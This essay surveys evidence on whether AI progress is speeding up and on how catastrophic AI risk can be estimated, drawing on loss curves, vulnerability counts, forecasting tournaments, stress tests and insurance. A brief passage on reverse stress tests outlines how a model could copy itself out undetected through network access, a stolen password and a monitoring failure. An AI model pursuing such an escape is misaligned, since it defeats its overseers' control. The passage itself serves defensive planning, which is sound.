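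Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a bent line to the figures for METR. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability a model gave to a typical next token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

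The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the loss had been falling by 0.044 a year, the same recent progress would be a 3.5-fold speed-up. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). There are also only a few models after the bend, so there is little data to check the steeper line against.

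Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, the philosopher who studied flawed risk estimates, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI used a small amount of text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. But that change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a bend in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the measurement explanation is unlikely.

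Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own models' losses on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's data but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

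| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points lower than o3. The limited evidence from open models is consistent with this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that ability among open models with the same loss still rises about half as fast as it does among the best open models.

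Loss and ability changed pace at different times. Ability began improving faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but according to Techkoll neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching change. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the loss stays the same.

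Anthropic's data give some independent support for a faster fall in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to drop faster that year, though the change was less clear because the loss had already been falling steadily. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the slopes are comparable. The last three models on Anthropic's curve are unreleased and date from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher ability score than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data.

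### Backlog, one-off speed-ups or feedback

A break in a trend isn't enough to identify its cause, and what happens next depends on the cause. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's loss fell quickly because two years of ordinary research took effect at once, which also let OpenAI use computing power that had been available all along. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

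A rough calculation shows that a backlog of research could plausibly explain why OpenAI's loss fell faster, even if research never sped up. The loss fell by 0.156 a year between February and November 2026, or about 0.12 in total. Two years of backlogged research plus nine months of new research would produce that fall if research had been lowering the achievable loss by about 0.043 a year throughout. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

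Anthropic's measurements of its models' ability are similarly hard to interpret. Scores on the company's own index followed a straight line until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up, which depend heavily on where the line bends. If it bends at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because the new slope then depends almost entirely on one jump. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a less capable family, scored within about a point of the old line. The LessWrong user dprkay found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched METR's plot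 of the data well.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread that began in 2024, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the whole industry had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast, but each company has doubled its speed only once. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same one that OpenAI had enjoyed earlier, from reinforcement learning on a large scale.

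The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no single company's growth rate rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. He notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue will grow 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 times in the second and 6.7 times in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

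The opposing view is that AI has started to speed up AI research. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has already crossed it. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

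These accounts predict different things for 2027. If gw is right, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow once the company has used up the backlog. If nostalgebraist is right, each company should keep improving at its new, steady rate. If Cotra is right, progress should speed up further with each generation of models. The data up to December 2026 fit all three reasonably well, so they are much stronger evidence for a break in ability than for any one cause of it. Only the feedback Cotra describes would clearly change the process of AI research itself, since the other two accounts involve people using familiar methods at different times.

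### Benchmarks and real work

All these measures might exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. He used each model's ECI score to estimate how long a task it should be able to complete with 80% success. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed and 41 times as long as Google's showed. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmarks implied tasks of 26.7 hours, while the internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

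Naam thinks the difference arises because benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. This is convincing in general, but the ratio may overstate the difference because some tasks that employees set are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only if the tasks are much shorter than those it completes 80% of the time. His comparison for September also compares the best model from any company with models in use at two companies.

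A constant ratio between benchmarks and real work would not affect a test for a break in the trend. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks, the lengths of both would double at the same pace. But Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, because ability on real work grew more slowly than the benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they show that a break on benchmarks need not mean an equal break in useful work. METR shares some of the concern about measurement. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

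### Software flaws, proofs and algorithms

METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for changes in the rate of public discoveries rather than using benchmarks. METR found the sharpest change in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. The last column below extends each 2026 count to a full year at the same rate.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
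|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI found many of the new flaws in cURL and OpenSSL. The reports credit AI with finding 15 of the 36 in cURL, and METR confirmed that AI found 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. For Microsoft, only 26 of the 1,927 reports mention AI. AI may have helped find more of the Microsoft flaws without being credited, or people may have searched harder because they feared what AI would find.

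In most of the data, serious flaws increased less than minor ones, but cURL is an exception. Two of its nine flaws in 2025 were above the lowest severity level, compared with 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence against the idea that AI only adds trivial reports.

Discovering a flaw does not in itself create a new danger, because the flaw was already in the software and developers can repair it once they know about it. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better sign of harm, and it has grown far less. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The share known to have been exploited therefore fell by about a quarter. VulnCheck warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months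 or years after its discovery, so a rise in attacks could still follow.

Mathematics had also sped up by August, though METR thought the evidence was weaker. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers online in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but a count of papers doesn't measure their value. METR therefore also looked at old lists of unsolved problems. Of the hundred or so on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, people solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more solutions followed in 2026, one of them to half a problem. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in about seven months is roughly 10%, which is too high to conclude from this list alone that the rate has changed.

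In 2026 AI also helped to disprove, with a counterexample, the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed in 1998. METR considers solutions to problems on such lists weak evidence of acceleration.

By August, METR had found no dramatic change in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods. Better software has raised the chess program Stockfish's rating by about 50 points a year since 2013, and AI has contributed almost nothing to that gain. In a contest to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but gains of that size were not unusual in the contest's history.

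The lack of a clear change in optimisation puzzled METR. In January 2026 researchers had reported that a simple model, run at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. AI companies had also announced many efficiency gains from their own AI tools.

METR suggests several reasons why some fields have changed more than others. People have spent heavily on using AI to search for software flaws, and some problems may suit language models better. Companies may also keep their discoveries secret, especially better methods of training AI. Public data could then show a break in ability long after it happened inside the companies.

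### Losses, incidents and productivity

Broader measures of harm have risen, but with no clear break that can be attributed to AI. Losses from cybercrime that Americans reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. They grew fastest in 2021, by 64%, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Growth was 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. Much of the money went to investment frauds, whose victims may not know whether the criminals used AI. The figures end before the surge in discovered software flaws, so they can't show whether that surge has led to more crime.

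Counts of AI incidents have a different weakness. As with Florida's hurricane losses, a rising total may reflect greater exposure rather than a more dangerous process. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a public database of incidents, counted 149 in 2023 and 233 in 2024, an increase of 56%. Over roughly the same period, the number of people using ChatGPT each week tripled, from about 100 million to 300 million. If all the incidents had involved such chatbots, the number per user would have roughly halved. But they also involved driverless cars, faked videos and much else, and the database depends on what journalists choose to report. For estimates of total harm, however, greater exposure is a real increase in risk.

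Productivity shows how far AI has changed the economy, though it measures benefit rather than harm. American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 and by about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019. In recent years it has grown by roughly 2% to 3%, which is faster than in the 2010s but within the range of the earlier computer boom. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI's abilities spread slowly into the economy.

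A moderate effect of AI would be hard to see in these figures. If yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and AI raises that average by half a point, each year of data adds an average of only 0.125 to the natural log of the odds that growth has changed. At that rate, it would take about 24 years to raise the odds twentyfold. A benchmark can show a doubling in the rate of progress within a year or two because its trend is much steadier.

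### From ability and harm to catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no series of past events to test for a change in the risk, and further years without one would be slow to reveal an increase. A break in the trend of AI ability is evidence about one cause of that risk. Suppose people or AI systems make ten attempts a year at something that could cause a catastrophe, one attempt in 1,000 gets past the first defences, and later defences stop 90% of those. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000. If greater ability gets five times as many attempts past the first defences, the risk rises to about 1 in 200. If the same ability also helps the later defences stop 98% of them, the risk returns to about 1 in 1,000. Benchmarks can reveal the greater ability, but the risk also depends on the number of attempts and the strength of the defences.

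Harm data cannot replace this missing information. A steady level of cybercrime is fairly good evidence that criminals have not yet gained a decisive advantage, but poor evidence about unreleased AI systems or failures that need abilities today's systems lack. Early signs of such failures inside AI companies would be more informative. dprkay points to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during tests called ExploitGym. But a single incident does not show a trend, and a rise in such reports might only mean that companies are disclosing more.

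### How forecasters fared

People who forecast AI progress in 2022 mostly underestimated its speed. That year the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, the institute later scored the 38 whose answers were known. Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

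| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought the olympiad result very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so they deserve more credit on that question. The four tests are not independent, because someone who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong about all of them. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the ratios for the four tests, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

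The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

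Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that changed slowly.

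This is good evidence for trusting trends on ordinary questions, but weaker evidence about when trends will break. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one of 50 unlikely events happens. A forecaster who gave each event 2% gets an average score of 0.0196. One who gave 50% to the event that happened and 12% to each of the others gets 0.0191. Their scores are almost the same, although only the second forecaster saw the important event as a serious possibility. Average accuracy over many questions where nothing unusual happens is therefore little help in identifying who will recognise a regime change.

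The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the forecasters who did best on the questions resolved so far were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe than the others. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, its accuracy scores offer little help in choosing between high and low estimates of catastrophic risk.

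## Estimating risk without a usable record

Governments, AI companies and insurers have to make decisions about AI without a record of past AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from. Some ask experts for probabilities, some look for base rates outside AI, and others use methods that don't require a probability. Banks and insurers have tried several of these methods on other risks, with mixed results.

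### Forecasts by scenario

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a process will change can estimate the risk separately for each possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such estimates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

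| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Turning these answers into a single estimate requires a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and everything else counts as slow, the two-regime formula gives a risk by 2050 of

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

With a 10% chance of rapid progress the result is 1.4%, and with a 50% chance it is 3%. The two possible rates differ by a factor of five, compared with 100 in the chemical plant example, so the probability of a regime change matters much less here. Whatever the chance of rapid progress, the estimate stays between 1% and 5%. The experts' two conditional forecasts therefore matter more, and both are judgements.

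The 25% is an assumption, because the institute published no probability for rapid progress with these results. The 23% chance it reported in 2025 came from asking experts to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed this out, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

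The calculation also leaves out the panel's moderate scenario. If moderate progress has a 50% chance and carries a 3% risk, and the slow and rapid scenarios have a 25% chance each, the total rises from 2% to 3%.

The panel began only in 2025, so its own record is short. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress in mathematics. That error is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but it is not evidence about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

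Forecasts of smaller disasters will test that better. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as later, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. They also expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. If progress were rapid but losses stayed near $46 billion, that would suggest the experts had overestimated how readily AI's abilities lead to harm.

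The medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, reports a chance of catastrophe above 10% under business as usual, but its definition includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion.

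### Wider reference classes

Good forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it. If AI has no close precedent, they can look for a base rate in a wider class of events. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects many such rates and combines them in several ways. Its estimates of the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows how much these estimates depend on what one compares AI with.

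| AI compared with | What he estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species | share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | chance that one causes extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | chance that one kills everyone | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
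| Known threats, such as asteroids | chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Each class resembles AI in one respect and differs in another. Arguments about superhuman AI are mostly about the effects of superior intelligence. That favours the comparison with species, but animals may die out for biological reasons that have no counterpart in AI. People have warned that asteroids, like AI, could end humanity, but asteroids don't pursue goals. Car recalls show that products often have serious faults, but they are little evidence about whether a fault in AI could kill everyone.

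Even within one reference class, the estimate can depend on how cases are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a prior that gives a probability of 0.5/(n+1) after n cases without extinction. His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 separate inventions. Sorting the same inventions into about seven categories and counting each category as a single case raises the estimate tenfold, to about 6%. Laplace's rule of succession would roughly double both figures.

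The result also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the comparisons with species and with known threats. The ordinary average of 6.7% and 0.005% is about 3.3%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.2%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two classes is right but doesn't know which, and the geometric mean suits someone who sees both figures as rough measurements of the same quantity. Freitas-Groff calculates both kinds, and his averages for extinction range from about 0.03% to 4%.

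This use of reference classes looks like the "reference class tennis" that Scott Alexander complained about, in which each side answers one comparison with another. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. On his figures, anyone who puts the risk of extinction far above 10% is relying heavily on what humans did to other species. This makes the estimates clearer, but the evidence that base rates improve forecasts comes from questions whose answers people later learned, and nobody can check whether they also help with a unique event like human extinction.

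His estimates also depend on the outcome. He estimates that superhuman AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources, which is far higher than his figures for extinction. Someone who counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe should therefore put the risk of catastrophe above his extinction figures.

### Stress tests before 2008

In a stress test, an analyst chooses a bad scenario and works out what would happen. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and would lose $7 billion if house prices fell by 20%. The analyst can conclude that the bank would survive with $3 billion left without knowing how likely such a fall is. The method therefore seems well suited to dangers with no track record.

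Before 2008, an American regulator applied such a test to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that together held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Each had to show that it could survive ten years of trouble in the housing market and a sharp change in interest rates. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that a company that passed had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

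Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, traced the failure partly to the model that converted the scenario into losses. The regulator had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the predicted rate. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, it was 16 times as likely. The test avoided guessing how often house prices fall, but it still depended on default frequencies from before lending changed.

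The scenario was also too mild. In the test, house prices rose for the first two and a half years and then fell 11% from their peak, while the actual fall was 18%. If the regulator had refitted the model every quarter and added variables such as credit scores, it would have found a shortage of capital a year earlier than it did. If it had also used the actual price fall, it would have found the shortage at the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues don't treat the mild scenario as proof of bad design, because guarding against every conceivable fall in prices could cost more than it is worth.

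Two rules weakened the test further. The law required the regulator to publish the whole model, which probably discouraged it from making changes. The test also covered only loans that the companies already had, although loans made in 2007 and 2008 contributed most to their failure. Testing only the AI models in use today would be a similar mistake if most of the danger came from next year's models.

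Banks' own tests did no better. Haldane recalls that when British officials asked banks to work out the effects of a recession like the one then under way, some said this would take months. He concluded that the banks had been using stress tests to manage regulation instead of risk.

### Do stress tests still reveal anything?

Regulators made stress tests tougher after the crisis, but economists disagree about how much the tests now reveal. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that the results have become predictable and reassuring. He describes a test as a function Δk = f(S), where S is the severity of the scenario and Δk is the change in banks' capital. Regulators can set S as high as they like, but they have to estimate f from past data, which come mostly from fairly calm periods or from crises in which governments helped the banks.

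Aikman's main example is the Bank of England's 2021 stress test. The scenario began with a fall in world output of about seven standard deviations, similar to the 2020 collapse. No large British bank fell below its capital requirement, while an estimate based on share prices implied a shortfall of £50 billion to £60 billion. The test assumed that banks could still borrow in the markets, although in 2020 those markets kept working only because central banks intervened on a huge scale. Aikman also suspects that regulators prefer good results, because bad ones would reflect poorly on their own supervision.

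The other explanation is that banks really have become much safer. Til Schuermann, also writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), reports that American banks had $486 billion of capital against $10.1 trillion of assets in 2006, and $2.1 trillion against $23.6 trillion in 2024. Capital therefore rose from 4.8% of assets to 8.9%. This is good evidence that banks can absorb larger losses than before, but it doesn't show that the tests estimate those losses correctly.

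Schuermann defends stress tests but thinks a single scenario is never enough, and he recommends at least three. In 2023 the Federal Reserve's main scenario was a recession with falling interest rates, while central banks were raising rates steeply to fight inflation. Rates cannot rise and fall at once, so one scenario could not cover both dangers.

Both economists favour reverse stress tests, which start from a disaster and work back to its possible causes. An AI developer might ask how one of its models could copy itself to outside computers without anyone noticing for a week. Suppose its engineers find that this would take network access, a stolen password and a failure of the monitoring system. Suppose they also find that a single administrator's account controls both the passwords and the monitoring. They can put the two under different accounts without knowing how often models try to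 escape. The exercise improves safety, but the engineers still couldn't say whether the remaining risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A developer that tests its own models also has the same reason as Aikman's regulators to prefer good results.

### Insurers and AI losses

To price a policy, insurers must estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. For AI, they have little basis for either estimate. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, found that generative AI strains the usual conditions for insurability, mainly because the largest possible losses are too big, average losses are high, and insurers know less about the risk than their customers do. According to Insurance News, the association's report also cites a "lack of historical loss data" as a reason for higher costs.

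Losses that arrive together are a further problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of an AI claim in a year. The insurer expects $10 million in claims and collects $15 million by charging each business $1,500. If the claims are independent, it has about a 95% chance of collecting enough to pay them all. But if every business uses the same AI model, and claims arise only from a single flaw that would affect them all at once, the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. Its expected cost is still $10 million a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, correlated losses had become one of the industry's main concerns by late 2025.

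Many American insurers responded by preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. That autumn AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators to approve exclusions, and WR Berkley's would apply to any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

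Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Under the broadest form, a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate, even if people did all the other work. Businesses could buy separate cyber cover when insurers began to exclude cyber risks from standard policies, but Rosanes reports that no state-approved replacement existed for generative AI.

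These figures count filings, not customers who have lost cover. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer said that insurers were still deciding how widely to use the forms, and that their decisions might not be clear until customers renewed their policies.

Some insurers in Britain, by contrast, now state expressly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes how cyber insurers have had to consider whether an AI system that acts by itself counts as an "attacker" under their policies. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, proposes that insurers offer full cover only to customers who manage AI risks well, as they already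 do with computer security. This would reduce losses even if nobody could estimate them precisely.

A first record of AI losses is now forming. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Ordinary businesses that use AI hardly appear in it, perhaps because they face little risk or because their losses take longer to reach court. *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* (Swift, 2026) reports that existing policies are expected to absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI as a separate class.

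Until they have enough data, insurers could borrow it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with the losses of a similar system and adding a small probability ε of an extreme failure. In one of his examples, an AI-driven robot replaces an ordinary one in a warehouse. If F is the distribution of losses from ordinary robots and G is a fat-tailed distribution of extreme losses, the distribution for the AI system is

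(1−ε)·F + ε·G.

Suppose ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average, extreme ones cost $50 million, and ε is 1 in 1,000. The average failure then costs about $60,000. Extreme failures account for $50,000 of that, and the borrowed data determine only the other $10,000. Perrier proposes that experts set ε and the fatness of the tail until real data arrive, so the most important part of the estimate again depends on expert judgement.

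The exclusions are evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to price, but not that the losses will be large. Insurance prices would also be a poor guide to the risk of a global catastrophe, because an insurer's liability stops at its policy limits, and it probably couldn't pay at all after the deaths of 800 million people.

### The case against using a number

Some critics think that governments should not use probabilities of an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only through past cases, theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

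Past cases work well for estimating risk in car insurance, where choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the estimate by only 20%. Some writers find no class of past cases similar enough to AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers know how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls as impact energy rises, so they can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and no comparable relation describes those.

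Without a usable record, estimates of risk rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer.

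Forecasters' scores can't settle who is right, according to a calculation in the essay. The calculation involves two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different questions, and a judge scores them by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

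Most of that trillion comes from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Only about 800 of those would help tell them apart, because the two disagree only about events with a true probability below 1%. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, that would be good evidence that the forecaster's 1% is too high. Scores can therefore show that a forecaster overestimates rare events, but only with more questions than tournaments usually ask. The 2022 tournament had 172, and most were not about such rare events. A forecaster who passed this test might still be wrong about AI, just as a good record on elections would not make someone's forecast of an alien landing credible.

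Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters should choose the higher end of their range.

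The point about who takes part is a good reason to discount surveys. The point about scoring is weaker, because much of the effect comes from averaging correctly. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%, whether or not the estimate will be scored. That average is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one.

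### What a number is for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words. One reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a million and another 1%. Defenders also point to successful forecasts of events with no obvious reference class. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This shows that judgement can work in geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. It is weaker evidence that judgement can work for extinction, because troop movements gave the Metaculus forecasters plenty of information.

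A better argument for using numbers is that they make contradictions easier to notice. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. The attack scenario alone then contributes 1% × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times her total. She has to change at least one of the three estimates, and she might never have noticed the conflict if she had said only that the risk was "very low".

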